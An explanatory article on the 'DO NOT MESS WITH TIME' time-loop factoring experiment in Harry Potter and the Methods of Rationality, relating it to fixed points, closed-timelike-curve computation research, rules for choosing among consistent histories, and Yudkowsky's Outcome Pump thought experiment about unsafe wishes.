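# "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME": the Time-Turner experiment in Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

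## The experiment and the gap in Harry's instructions

In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry tries to factor a number by time travel and reads the message "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" on a piece of paper. The novel is fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and the founder of the discussion site LessWrong, who published it online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. It retells J. K. Rowling's story with a Harry who grew up in a scientist's house and runs experiments on magic. Readers argued over the chapters as they came out in a series of LessWrong threads. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 5* lists links to the series, which began on 27 May 2010. Most commentary on the message is in forum threads like these, and the phrase is not an established term in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems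 do what people intend.

Harry's experiment depends on the Time-Turner, a device in the Harry Potter stories that sends its user back in time by whole hours. In an author's note on Pottermore, Rowling admits that she went "far too light-heartedly" into time travel. She explains that wizards who could go back and undo their problems left little room for later plots, and recalls smashing the remaining Time-Turners in a later book. Yudkowsky kept the device and spelled out its limits. In his *Chapter 14* (2015), Professor McGonagall gives Harry one to treat a sleep disorder. Each spin of the hourglass takes the user back one hour, nobody can go back more than six hours or use the device more than six times in a day, and nobody can change the past. Harry reasons that reality computes itself "in one sweep", so a traveller's actions in the past are already part of the history that everyone else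 lived through, and there is no earlier version of events to correct.

A stable time loop is a history in which the thing that arrives from the future leads someone to send back exactly that thing. A fixed point of a rule f is an input that the rule returns unchanged, so that f(x) = x. The rule "square the number" has the fixed points 0 and 1, and the rule "add 2" has none. Harry plans to write himself a rule whose only fixed point is the answer he wants.

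### The scene

The experiment opens *Chapter 17*, "Locating the Hypothesis". At 7:24 on a Thursday morning, Harry finds a book with a table of the first ten thousand primes and hands it to Anthony Goldstein, a boy in his dormitory. He asks Anthony to pick two three-digit primes, keep them secret and multiply them. He also asks him to do the multiplication twice, because Harry is not sure what will happen to himself "or the universe" if the product is wrong. Anthony's answer is 181,429.

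Harry runs down into the cavern level of his magical trunk, sees on his watch that it is 7:28, and shuts his eyes. This is standard practice. McGonagall had told him that the earlier self should close his eyes at a known time so that the later self can pass. After about thirty seconds he hears steps and the trunk sliding shut. When he looks, he finds a folded piece of paper on the floor and names it Paper-2. He then tears a sheet off his own pad and names it Paper-1. They are the same sheet an hour apart, and their ragged edges match.

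Before unfolding Paper-2, Harry goes over his rule. He will read Paper-2, write something on Paper-1 based on its contents, study for an hour, go back in time, and leave Paper-1 on the floor for his earlier self to find. He unfolds Paper-2 and reads, in slightly shaky handwriting, DO NOT MESS WITH TIME. He copies the words onto Paper-1, also in slightly shaky handwriting, folds it, and decides not to try anything like this again until he is at least fifteen. Yudkowsky does not narrate the trip back, but Harry must have made it, since the paper was on the floor.

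### The rule as a function

Let f be the rule that takes what Harry reads on Paper-2 to what he writes on Paper-1.

| Harry reads | Harry writes |
| --- | --- |
| a blank paper | 101 × 101 |
| a × b, where the product is 181,429 | a × b, unchanged |
| a wrong pair a × b, where b + 2 is no more than 997 | a × (b + 2) |
| a wrong pair a × b, where b + 2 is more than 997 and a is less than 997 | (a + 2) × 101 |
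| 997 × 997 | nothing, leaving the paper blank |

The limits, 101 and 997, are the smallest and largest three-digit primes. Every prime above 2 is odd, so going up in steps of 2 skips none of them. There are 449 odd numbers in that range, which makes 449 × 449 = 201,601 pairs.

Paper-1 becomes Paper-2, so Harry must write what he has already read. Suppose he reads 101 × 101 on Paper-2. The product is 10,201, which is wrong, so he writes 101 × 103. But then he would have read 101 × 103 in the first place. Every other wrong pair leads to the same contradiction, because the rule always changes at least one of the two numbers. This includes the special cases. Reading 101 × 997 leads Harry to write 103 × 101, reading 997 × 997 leads him to leave the paper blank, and finding a blank paper leads him to write 101 × 101. Under these rules, only a pair with the right product avoids the contradiction.

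Harry's rule allows more than one stable loop, though he concludes that the only one is the loop in which Paper-2 holds the two prime factors. The factors are 397 and 457, and the rule returns both 397 × 457 and 457 × 397 unchanged, so it has two fixed points among the 201,601 pairs he counts through. (Jon Garcia, commenting on the LessWrong page of Yudkowsky's earlier chapter, expects the paper to read 457 × 397, although a count upwards from 101 × 101 would reach 397 × 457 first.) Read literally, the rule also has fixed points outside those pairs, such as 1 × 181,429, because Harry limits the numbers he counts through but not the numbers he might find on Paper-2. The order of the prime factors makes no difference to him, but finding 1 × 181,429 would leave him without them.

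It is easy to misread the rule as a search. The GitHub user homedirectory (2022), in *HPMOR*, turned it into a short Python program that starts at 101 × 101 and works upwards until it finds the product. In that order 397 × 457 is the 66,631st pair, and the program has to test all the pairs before it. Harry expects to do one multiplication. The instruction to add 2 is there so that a wrong paper contradicts itself, and if the plan works he never carries it out. (For a number this small he hardly needs the trick. Dividing 181,429 by each three-digit prime in his book would have brought him to 397 on the fifty-third try.)

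### Easy to check, hard to find

The same method works for any problem where Harry can list the candidate answers in order and test each one quickly. If the candidate on the paper passes the test, he copies it. If it fails, he writes down the next one, and after the last candidate he starts again from a blank sheet. As before, a wrong candidate makes him write something different from what he received, so only right answers are fixed points. Harry runs only one test, however long the list is. He thinks of using the method on combination locks and passwords, and to find the hidden entrance to Slytherin's Chamber of Secrets if he can work out a systematic way to describe every location in the castle.

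This explains his remark that he would have shown "that P=NP once you had a Time-Turner". P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check that fast. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Nobody has settled whether P and NP are the same class, though most experts expect that they are not. Scott Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), put the confidence that they differ at 96%.

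With a Time-Turner, finding an answer would take about as much work as checking one. Harry's claim is limited to that case by the words "once you had a Time-Turner", so his trick would not settle whether P=NP for ordinary computers. When he adds that the trick is more general than P=NP, he is presumably thinking of the locks and the Chamber, where the test is a physical act, such as trying a combination, and nobody needs to have stated the problem mathematically.

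The argument also explains why Harry fussed over Anthony's arithmetic. If Anthony had got the product wrong, there might have been no pair of numbers that gave it. In that case f would have had no fixed point on the grid, because every paper Harry could read would have led him to write a different one. Since the past cannot change, something outside the rule would have had to happen. Harry had therefore seen that the experiment might end in something he had not planned for if it had no numerical solution, but he does not seem to have considered that this could also happen when a solution existed.

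### A paper with words on it

Harry's rule covers a blank paper and a paper with two numbers, but not a paper with words. The Python version by homedirectory has the same gap. Harry also didn't plan for finding no paper on the floor. He might then have given up and gone to breakfast, which would also have been a consistent history.

The gap in Harry's instructions matters because consistency depends on what he would actually do, and his rule describes only what he intends to do. Let g be the function that takes each possible paper to whatever Harry would write after reading it. If he keeps to his plan, g agrees with f on blank papers and on numbers. But g also has a value for every other paper, such as a shopping list or a threat. Harry's proof that the factors are the only stable loop is nearly correct, but it applies to f. To rule out other loops, he would have needed to know g, meaning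 how he would react to anything that could fit on a sheet of paper.

The chapter shows what g returns for one message. Reading DO NOT MESS WITH TIME frightens Harry enough that he drops the experiment and copies the words, so g returns the message unchanged, which makes it a fixed point. The handwriting is also consistent, since a scared boy writes with a shaky hand. Most other messages would probably fail, because a message can appear on Paper-2 only if reading it makes Harry write the same thing. If Paper-2 had held a cheerful greeting, Harry might well have written something different, and then the greeting could never have been there to read. A short, alarming order to stop is a good candidate for a fixed point, but it is unlikely to be the only one.

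Harry abandoned his plan, though strictly he broke no instruction, because he had none for this case. One could argue that he still broke his own protocol, and that a steadier experimenter would have got the factors. The logic of the loop is the same either way, because a rule that Harry would drop under pressure constrains history only as far as he would keep it. Readers have proposed ways to make him keep it, and these belong with the comparison to Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs.

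Harry wrote the message by copying what he had already read, and what he had read was the message he went back and wrote. He tore the paper off his pad that morning, but nobody ever thought up the words. The experiment was meant to produce information that nobody had worked out, so the factors would have had no originator either. If it had worked, Harry would have copied 397 × 457 from one paper onto another, and neither he nor any later self would have divided anything.

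### What the chapter makes of it

Harry calls the outcome the scariest experimental result in the history of science, and then Yudkowsky moves on to a flying lesson. At 3:32 that afternoon Harry is still wobbly, and keeps wondering how that loop "had been selected" out of "a rather large space of possibilities". He has found the weak point in his reasoning, which is that he counted only pairs of numbers as possibilities, when they included everything he might read and react to. The chapter does not answer his question, and without some rule for choosing among consistent histories, there is no reason to expect the factors rather than the warning.

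Nothing in the scene involves artificial intelligence. The chapter's explicit lesson comes later the same day, in the headmaster's office, when Dumbledore advises Harry to carry his father's rock everywhere and admits that he cannot think of a reason. Harry calls this mistake "privileging the hypothesis". He imagines a million boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and detectors that always go off for the diamond and go off half the time for an empty box. Each detector halves the number of false candidates, so it takes about twenty to get down to one true candidate and one false one, and only one or two more to decide between them. Most of the evidence is needed just to find a possibility worth considering. A detective who has no evidence and asks whether Mortimer Snodgrass committed the murder has skipped that step. Dumbledore replies that the comparison may not hold, since a murder has one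 culprit while many courses of action can be wise at once. Harry is still looking for an answer when the headmaster changes the subject.

Harry does not apply this argument to the morning's message, but it holds there too. The experiment gave him only a paper that he would copy if he read it. This is not evidence that anyone sent the message, let alone that Time itself or an older Harry did. Readers imagine a sender because the warning is in plain English.

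## Which self-consistent history happens

The novel doesn't explain why Harry found a warning on the floor rather than the factors. Researchers have studied machines like his since at least 1991. They have explained what a time loop could compute and what other conditions it would need to compute the answer someone wants.

### Computing with a loop

Moravec (1991), in *Time Travel and Computing*, imagines a circuit component with a negative delay, which outputs a signal a fixed time before receiving it. Suppose a box takes a rough answer to a problem and returns a better one. A programmer would normally feed each result back in until the answer was good enough. With a negative delay, the result travels back in time to become the first approximation. The box's input must then equal its output, so the machine produces a fixed point, usually a perfect answer, as soon as someone switches it on.

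Moravec applies this to the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. His box measures the tour it receives and returns it unchanged if it is no longer than a set limit. Otherwise, the box returns the next tour on a list. Harry's rule does the same with pairs of numbers. Moravec also considers putting a person in the box, who would receive a correct tour, measure it, copy it out and send it back, without ever seeing a wrong one.

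The physicist Todd Brun took factoring as his example, as Harry does. Brun (2003), in *Computers with closed timelike curves can solve hard problems*, assumes a computer with access to a closed timelike curve, the physicists' name for a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. To factor a number N, the computer takes these steps:

1. It looks in a register that its future self can set.
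2. If the number there is greater than 1 and divides N, it skips to step 4.
3. Otherwise it tries 2, 3, 4 and so on up to the square root of N until it finds a divisor. If there is none, it takes N itself.
4. It sends the result back to the moment of step 1, and prints it.

Suppose the register holds nothing useful at step 1. The computer then searches, finds a divisor and sends it back to step 1, so the register did hold something useful, which is a contradiction. In the only consistent history, the register holds a divisor from the start and the computer skips the search. The search loop never runs, but the method depends on it, because without it an empty register would be consistent too. Brun compares this with an old story about an inventor who builds a time machine from instructions that her older self sends her. That story would also be consistent if the instructions had never come,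 so nothing forces them to appear.

As written, the program also accepts 181,429 itself, which Brun did not want. The number is greater than 1 and divides itself, so if the register holds it, the computer sends it back and prints it as if it were prime. Requiring a divisor smaller than N would fix this, although the computer would then have to search when N is prime.

Brun discusses two other loopholes. For a large enough N, the search would outlast the computer, or even the universe. The program would never reach step 4, so an empty register would be consistent. An empty register would also be consistent if the closed timelike curve were so short that the search ended after the last moment from which the computer could send anything back. Brun proposes splitting the range of possible divisors in half repeatedly, until each piece is short enough to search quickly. At every level, the computer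 first looks for an answer from the future. A search at the lowest level would finish and send its result back, so the result must already be there and the search does not run. The same argument then applies to each level above. The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of N.

Harry's version needs no such repair. A wrong paper contradicts itself after one multiplication, which fits easily into his hour.

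### Letting probabilities go round the loop

*Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) works out exactly which problems such computers could solve efficiently. It counts only methods in which the computation inside the loop is short, because one lasting 10^1000 years would be impractical even if its answer arrived early. Its simplest example is again Harry's rule, with whole numbers in place of pairs.

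They use a condition that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1991. Deutsch lets a probability distribution go round the time loop, and requires only that it come out the same as it went in. In the grandfather paradox, a man goes back and kills his grandfather, so he is never born, so he cannot go back. Under Deutsch's condition, he is born with probability 1/2, so he prevents his birth with probability 1/2, which leaves the probability that he is born at 1/2. Even a rule with no fixed point has a distribution that comes out unchanged.

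This condition could still have been met if Anthony had multiplied wrongly and no pair on the grid had given his product. Harry's rule would then lead from one paper to the next through a cycle of 201,602, one for each pair plus the blank sheet, and the condition holds if all are equally likely. Harry would find a random paper and write the next one in the cycle. In the many-worlds account that Deutsch favours, the sheet would arrive in a different branch from the one it left, so nobody would have to write two different things on the same sheet.

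Aaronson and Watrous proved that a computer with a closed timelike curve could efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those an ordinary computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, with no limit on time. One example is whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n × n Go board. Nobody knows a quick way to check an answer to such a question, so copying whatever passes a test will not work.

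Their construction sends a snapshot of a long computation round the loop, along with one bit for its answer. Each trip moves the computation forward by one step. When the computation ends, the machine writes the answer into the bit and starts again. The only probability distribution the loop leaves unchanged is spread evenly over every step of the computation, with the correct answer attached to each, so any snapshot drawn from it comes with the answer. Brun had also claimed that his method could solve PSPACE problems. Aaronson and Watrous reply that Brun's loops seem to carry single definite values, which would limit them to problems with checkable answers.

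### More than one consistent history

In all these schemes, the designer tries to make sure that every consistent outcome gives the right answer. *Causal Universes* (Yudkowsky, 2012) uses a small example to show how easily there can be more than one consistent outcome. The example is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Yudkowsky takes a 4 × 4 grid and keeps these rules, except that on the second tick the cell at (2,2) takes its state from its own state on the third tick, instead of from its neighbours on the first.

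From the same starting grid, that cell can now travel back dead or alive. Both histories obey every rule, so the rules do not determine what happens, even though each one is deterministic. A computer could find all the permitted histories by brute force. Sixteen cells over three ticks make 48 bits, so it would have to check 2^48 candidates, or about 281 trillion, which Yudkowsky considers practical for a cluster of ordinary processors. But the search would not determine which permitted history happens. Yudkowsky's post shows the one with the dead cell, and the only reason he can give is that Alex, whom he had asked for an example, happened to pick it.

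Harry is in the same position. He would copy a paper bearing the factors in either order, the warning, or any of an unknown number of other messages. A further selection rule is needed to determine which one he receives.

### Rules for choosing

One possible rule is that history repeats in an outer time until it is consistent. Yudkowsky describes a computer that simulates a universe and saves its state every nanosecond. When someone travels back, the computer loads an old state, adds the traveller and continues. He offers this as a model of time travel that changes the past, but the computer could also keep reloading until the paper Harry sends matches the paper he found. The people inside would remember only the last pass. Moravec describes a similar process, in which a message keeps altering the history that produced it until the two agree, and he notes that the simplest history in which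 this can stop is one with no message.

Two calculations, which are this article's own, show how such a rule can go wrong. (So are the other figures for Harry's chances below.) Start with a blank paper, from which Harry's rule takes 66,631 passes to reach 397 × 457. Suppose that on each pass there is a chance p that Harry takes fright and writes a warning, which the next Harry copies. The paper has then settled, and the process stops. The chance of reaching the factors first is (1 − p)^66,631. This is about 51% if p is 0.00001, and 0.13% if p is 0.0001. Even a Harry who panics only once in ten thousand tries will almost certainly end up with a warning. (Yudkowsky adds that loading an old state ends the world that was running and kills everyone in it, so success would cost more than 66,000 worlds.)

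Another rule assigns each history its ordinary probability, discards the histories that contradict themselves, and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1. Seth Lloyd and colleagues developed this idea in 2011 as a theory of post-selected closed timelike curves. Some of Yudkowsky's readers independently reached the similar idea that a loop is more likely the more reliably it causes itself.

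The second calculation gives every pair on the grid the same starting weight, then multiplies it by the chance that Harry copies that pair after reading it. The two right answers have a total weight of about 2. If Harry wrongly accepts a bad pair once in 10,000 checks, each wrong pair has a weight of only 0.0001, but the 201,599 wrong pairs have a total weight of about 20. Harry would therefore find the factors about 9% of the time. Although he rarely makes mistakes, he would usually find a wrong pair and make a mistake in checking it.

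| Error rate | Chance of the factors under repeated passes, if the error is writing a warning | Chance of the factors under weighting, if the error is accepting a wrong pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.13% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 51% | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 94% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.3% | 99% |

The last column leaves out papers with words on them. A sentence that Harry would always copy has the same weight as one correct pair if both start with equal weight. If there are a thousand such sentences, the chance of getting the factors is about 0.2%, even if his arithmetic is perfect.

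Deutsch proposed that when several distributions satisfy his condition, the one with the greatest entropy (the most spread out) occurs. Yudkowsky's cell would then be alive half the time. For Harry, the outcome would be spread evenly over everything he would reliably copy, so a large number of possible warnings would again make the factors an unlikely result.

Errors have different effects under Deutsch's condition than under weighting. If Harry accepts a wrong pair once in 10,000 times, it does little harm, because the other 9,999 times he moves on to the next pair. But if he rejects a right pair once in 10,000 times, he has to go through most of the grid before he gets back to a right one, and the factors again turn up only about 9% of the time.

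A warning can do much more damage. Aaronson and Watrous describe two almost identical operations whose fixed points have nothing in common, so a tiny error can change the outcome completely. The same could happen to Harry. Suppose he always copies the warning when he finds it, and once in a million times, seeing the correct factors scares him into writing it. Probability then moves from the factors to the warning and never back. The only distribution that the loop leaves unchanged is the one where he always finds the warning.

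Some readers suggest instead that the simplest loop is the one that happens. This seems to explain why ambitious experiments fail, but it is hard to apply without a measure of simplicity. If the simplest history is one without time travel, Harry should have found no paper at all. If it is the one with the shortest message, he should have found "397 x 457", which has 9 characters, rather than the warning, which has 21. A defender could consider the simplicity of the whole history, including Harry's thoughts, but nobody has a way to measure that.

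### Whether a better checker would help

Harry's error rate has to be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of wrong candidates under weighting, or 1 divided by the number of passes under repeated passes. Either way, if the search space is ten times as large, his error rate has to be about one-tenth as high.

Repeating the check can achieve this accuracy, because the error probabilities of independent checks multiply. If Harry does each multiplication twice and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly passing a bad pair, both will pass it only once in 100 million times. The wrong pairs then have a total weight of 0.002, and his chance of finding the factors rises to 99.9%. To find a 1,024-bit prime factor, a computer would have to choose among roughly 10^308 candidates, and 78 independent checks of the same quality would be enough. Aaronson and Watrous reach a similar conclusion for their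 own construction, where the error must be well below 2^−(p+1) for a loop of p bits. Known error-correction methods can achieve this even if every part of the circuit has a constant error rate.

A more reliable checker protects the scheme from arithmetic errors if they are independent, but not from an accident that defeats all the checks at once. Suppose one run in a trillion ends with a fault that sends the register's contents back unread. With 10^308 candidates, histories with that fault outweigh the correct one by about 10^296 to 1, however many checks the programmer has added. Scott Aaronson suggested in 2011 that computer failures might become the norm in a world with closed timelike curves, and weighting would explain why. Moravec had made a similar point about paradoxes. He expected some odd accident to prevent every one, perhaps by disabling the time machine. If a problem has no solution,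 the faulty histories are the only consistent ones, so a fault becomes certain.

DO NOT MESS WITH TIME is a failure of this second kind. Planning to do every multiplication ten times would not have helped Harry, because the paper had no numbers on it to multiply.

### Later loops in the novel

An episode that same Thursday afternoon tests the simplest-loop rule. In *Chapter 17*, Gregory Goyle flies off with Neville Longbottom's glass ball, and Harry bets that he can get it without moving from where he stands. He tells a boy to dig in a bare patch of ground, intending to later go back in time and bury a treasure map there. The boy finds nothing, so Harry drops the plan, which is consistent with the empty ground. He then asks someone to look in the grass where Neville fell. The ball is there, although Goyle is still holding it, because Harry will later win it from Goyle and take it back in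 time.

If the simplest loop always happened, the grass should have been empty, as the ground was. Weighting histories by probability explains the scene better. Another boy remarks that Harry will "keep trying until something works", so nothing would ever turn up only if Harry ran out of ideas, which is unlikely.

Much later, Harry works out a way to influence which history happens. In *Chapter 91*, after a troll has killed his friend Hermione, he realises that he could have committed to finding someone after lunch to send a message two hours back, to a teacher who could have reached her in time. But he might have heard of her death before he sent anything, and known that it was too late. He wonders if the basic guideline should be never to risk learning that you are too late before you have gone back. The history without a message is consistent only if the news stops him from sending one,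 so he can rule it out by making sure that the news cannot reach him first.

Dumbledore also seems to get useful information from a warning. He is about to travel into the past, on a trip connected with a restaurant called Mary's Place, when he learns from the same effect that he should not go. This leads him and his colleagues to suspect Harry. Whether that inference is sound depends on the selection rule. If the simplest loop is the one that happens, the warning would come whether or not anything was wrong with the trip, because staying at home is always simpler than travelling. Under weighting, a harmless trip would usually go ahead, so a warning is evidence that the trip would have clashed with something that had already happened, such as another person's time travel. Repeated passes would give the same kind of evidence, because a self-contradictory trip would cause further passes until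 something stopped it.

Dumbledore's reasoning therefore fits either of those rules better than it fits simplicity. But it is weak evidence about how time works in the story because, as some readers pointed out, Yudkowsky could pick whichever loop suited the plot.

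## The Outcome Pump and the reading of time as an optimizer

Harry let an unknown rule settle which consistent history would happen. Three years before writing that scene, Yudkowsky had imagined a time machine whose user sets the rule. The Outcome Pump, described in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), is a pocket device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A user who points its sensors at a coin, specifies heads and tosses the coin will see heads. The Pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English. Physicists in the story hold that a future containing a reset is inconsistent and never happens, so using the Pump kills nobody.

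### How the Pump changes the odds

The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability. In Yudkowsky's example, a fair coin has a 99% chance of causing a reset if it lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails. There is no reset after 1 in 100 heads and 99 in 100 tails, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, an outcome's new probability is its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of not causing a reset, with the products scaled to add to 1.

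Statisticians call this conditioning. The same weighting rule might have determined what Harry found on the floor, but the Pump adds a target. Different routes to the same outcome keep their ordinary relative probabilities. If a coin that lands heads usually falls flat, but bounces off a table leg first one time in fifty, someone using the Pump to get heads will also see the bounce one time in fifty.

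Yudkowsky also imagines a machine that spits out money. The user sets a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10, 99.99999% for $100, and so on for larger sums. He says this tends to produce as large a sum as possible, even if the user doesn't know the maximum. Whether it does depends on how rare the large sums are. These settings multiply the odds of $100 over $10 by ten. If the machine ordinarily pays $10 a thousand times as often as $100, the user will still see $10 a hundred times as often.

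Asking for something too unlikely makes the time machine break down before the outcome can occur. A broken Pump cannot reset anything, so conditioning on no reset keeps the histories in which it breaks as well as those in which the user gets the wish. If the Pump breaks once in a billion uses and the wish has a one-in-a-trillion chance of coming true, a breakdown is a thousand times as likely as success.

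### The burning building

In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair, their mother is trapped in a burning building, and nobody is near enough to hear a shout. The user holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, has the Pump's software match it to her whole body, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body into the air.

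The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and any history in which someone presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1. This should rule out anything that upsets the user enough to press the button. But as the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills them.

Yudkowsky then tries a patch that forbids spreading the building's materials over too large a volume, but the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Further patches would run into the same trouble, because the user asked for distance but also wanted her alive, unburned and not terrified. The user would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her, but might hesitate to accept the death of a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A human rescuer wouldn't need to be told any of this, because they would never think of blowing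 up the building.

### From a plot device to a general idea

The Pump grew out of a science-fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls that in 2002, when he was trying to write it, he thought of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. The story was about a physical effect across time that narrowed what could happen. If C had to happen, then B, which led to C, had to happen earlier, and A, which led to B, before that. The effect brought about C as reliably as a planner would have, without thinking or evolving.

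With a third example, he could no longer treat the subject as a contrast between two things. He arrived at the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes, with or without a mind. He says that talk of "goals" had misled him, because people who imagine a goal also imagine someone who wants it. It makes sense to imagine an AI realizing that its goals aren't what its programmers meant, but not to imagine an Outcome Pump realizing this.

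A dispute in the comments on that post shows the problem with such a broad definition. A reader called Roko offered a program that alternates between outputting A and B forever as an example of an agent that maximizes nothing. Another commenter replied that it maximizes a score that gives 1 to alternating histories and 0 to all others. Roko answered that by this standard every agent trivially maximizes something. The same problem applies to time loops. Harry's rule does squeeze 201,601 pairs of numbers down to two, but we can't predict anything by calling time an optimizer until we specify which histories it favours.

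### The argument over Harry's loop

Yudkowsky applied the idea to the novel in the first LessWrong thread about it, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010). A reader had complained that Harry wasted the Time-Turner, arguing that a firm disposition to act can shape events even if the occasion to act never arises. Suppose Harry would always send back a warning after a friend's fatal fall. Then no friend can die in a fall that Harry had no warning of, because his response would contradict it. The reader was surprised to have to explain this to Yudkowsky, who invented timeless decision theory, a theory of choice built on such reasoning.

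Yudkowsky answered that he understood the point and had written unpublished fiction about it before he invented the theory. Because the only principle Harry had worked out so far was DO NOT MESS WITH TIME, Yudkowsky thought it might be dangerous to "try and blackmail reality". He added that evolutionary biology had not stopped him from thinking of optimization processes as people, and that time travel was the first one alien enough to do so.

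Harry's plan can fairly be called blackmail. He arranges for a contradiction to occur unless the factors turn up, and assumes that they are the only way to avoid it. Another reader compared the plan to the Outcome Pump, reasoning that nobody can know which stable loop will result.

A third reader imagined Harry telling McGonagall that if she gives him 1 Galleon now, he will go back an hour and hand her 100. She doesn't remember receiving the money. If she would therefore refuse to pay, a history in which she never received it is consistent. If she had committed to paying anyway, that history would contradict itself, so she does better to commit. But this holds only if Harry keeps his word. As someone replied, her not remembering the money is good evidence that he won't, or that something has happened to her memory. Her commitment rules out the history in which she refuses to pay, but not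 those in which another part of the arrangement fails.

### Repairing the rule

One reader suggested the obvious fix for the case Harry's rule left out, which is to treat anything other than a pair of numbers in the right range as a blank paper. Harry would then respond to DO NOT MESS WITH TIME by writing 101 × 101, so the warning could never have appeared. The reply was that a loop can also be consistent if Harry fails to follow the rule, for example because he panics anyway or dies during the experiment.

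The repair helps more than this reply suggests. If every paper started with equal weight, and there were a thousand sentences that Harry would always copy, his chance of finding the factors would fall to about 0.2%. If the new policy fails for each sentence only once in a thousand times, those sentences have a combined weight of 1, against 2 for the factors, and his chance rises to about 67%. If it fails only once in a million times, his chance is 99.95%.

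Death is a smaller threat under the same assumptions. If Harry dies, he sends nothing back, so his death is consistent only if the floor was empty. Even if something stops him from making the trip once in a thousand times, that history has a weight of 0.001, compared with 2.

This changes if a right answer has to turn up by ordinary luck. One reader proposed that a wizard guess the answer at random, write it down and forget it. Much later, he solves the problem properly and sets up a loop that is consistent only if the guess was right. To make sure he follows the plan, he puts himself under the Imperius Curse, a spell that compels obedience, and adds every protective spell he can find. For Harry's number, a random guess is right about one time in 100,000. If the protections fail one time in 1,000, a failure is about a hundred times as likely as a right guess.

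Another reader had seen the difficulty and replied that a breach of the spells would have to be much less likely than a correct guess. No spell could be that reliable for a large number. Harry could therefore have avoided his particular mistake, as the defenders of the repair argue, but the critics are right that a better instruction cannot guarantee the result.

### Whether time is a person or the author

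Some readers thought the talk of optimization implicitly treated time as a person. One reader had proposed that simple uses of the Time-Turner are safe and that complicated ones, such as factoring, are risky because they matter to the universe. Another called this way of ranking uses extremely anthropomorphic, and the first blamed the limits of ordinary language. Jon Garcia, commenting on the LessWrong page of Yudkowsky's Chapter 14, explicitly proposed a sentient "Narrator" outside spacetime who nudges events until they are consistent.

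The scene doesn't need a sender other than Harry, whose fright is enough to explain the message. One reader pointed out that the message came from Harry, and compared looking for a further sender to inventing a special force to explain siphons, which gravity and pressure already explain. Another defended the idea of a further sender, noting that magic in these stories often seems to involve something with a simple mind, which makes the idea less foolish there than it would be in physics.

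Other readers said that only Yudkowsky, as the author, selected the outcome. One had predicted that factoring would fail, since otherwise the story would be about time travel instead of rationality. Someone replied that plots need reliable laws too, because a cliffhanger has no drama without gravity. Their objection that Yudkowsky chose the outcome limits what the plot can show about time loops, but it doesn't affect the reasoning about Harry's rule, which would have allowed the warning no matter who chose.

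### What the Pump has that the loop lacks

The Pump has a target that doesn't depend on what its user does later. Harry's loop only has to be consistent, and he hoped his rule would make the factors the sole consistent result. The factors are the target only as long as he follows that rule, so the target disappears when he loses his nerve.

The Outcome Pump and Harry's experiment therefore fail differently. The Pump meets its stated condition, because the mother ends up far from the building, but the result disappoints the user. Harry gets no factorization of 181,429, and the only condition that history met was one that every possible history had to meet.

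A Pump would have suited Harry well. He could have drawn two three-digit odd numbers at random and set the Pump to reset unless their product was 181,429. A warning would not have stopped the resets. If the Pump broke down once in a billion uses, he would have got the factors about 9,999 times in 10,000. Unlike a wish for a rescue, a wish for factors can be stated completely in a line of arithmetic, so the complexity of human values played no part in his failure.

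### Whether the Pump is a malicious genie

Yudkowsky divides genies into those you can safely tell to do what you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those too weak or stupid to matter. He puts the Pump in the second group. Some readers objected that the Pump isn't trying to twist anyone's words. It reruns events until the condition holds, so the user should get the most ordinary way of meeting it, and firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than gas main explosions throw them out. On this view, only wishes that would ordinarily be very unlikely to come true are dangerous. The objectors had in mind quantilizers, proposed AI systems that choose at random among the better actions in an ordinary range instead of taking the best one.

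We can test this with the building example. The ordinary chances in the table are illustrative guesses. In the third column, the Pump never resets if the mother is more than 40 metres from the centre, and otherwise resets 99.9% of the time. In the last column, the chance that the Pump doesn't reset is 1 at 100 metres from the centre and falls tenfold for every 10 metres closer.

| The mother after 20 minutes | Ordinary chance | Any distance over 40 metres | The further the better |
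| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alive, 50 metres away | 10% | 66% | 8.7% |
| Carried out dead, 50 metres away | 5% | 33% | 4.3% |
| Thrown 100 metres by an explosion | 0.001% | 0.007% | 87% |
| Still inside | 85% | 0.6% | 0.0007% |

With the simple threshold, the explosion almost never happens, as the objectors say. The Pump raises the mother's chance of survival from 10% to 66%, but there is still a one-in-three chance that someone carries out her body, because the target doesn't require her to be alive. The steeper target is closer to the one in Yudkowsky's story, and it makes the explosion the most likely result by far.

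The Regret Button also works better than the story suggests. If the user would press it 99% of the time after the mother's death, the mother's chance of survival under the steeper target rises from 8.7% to about 90%. When the button fails, the cause is more likely to be a user too stunned to move than a falling beam. But if the target were ten thousand times steeper between 50 and 100 metres, the mother would probably die despite the button.

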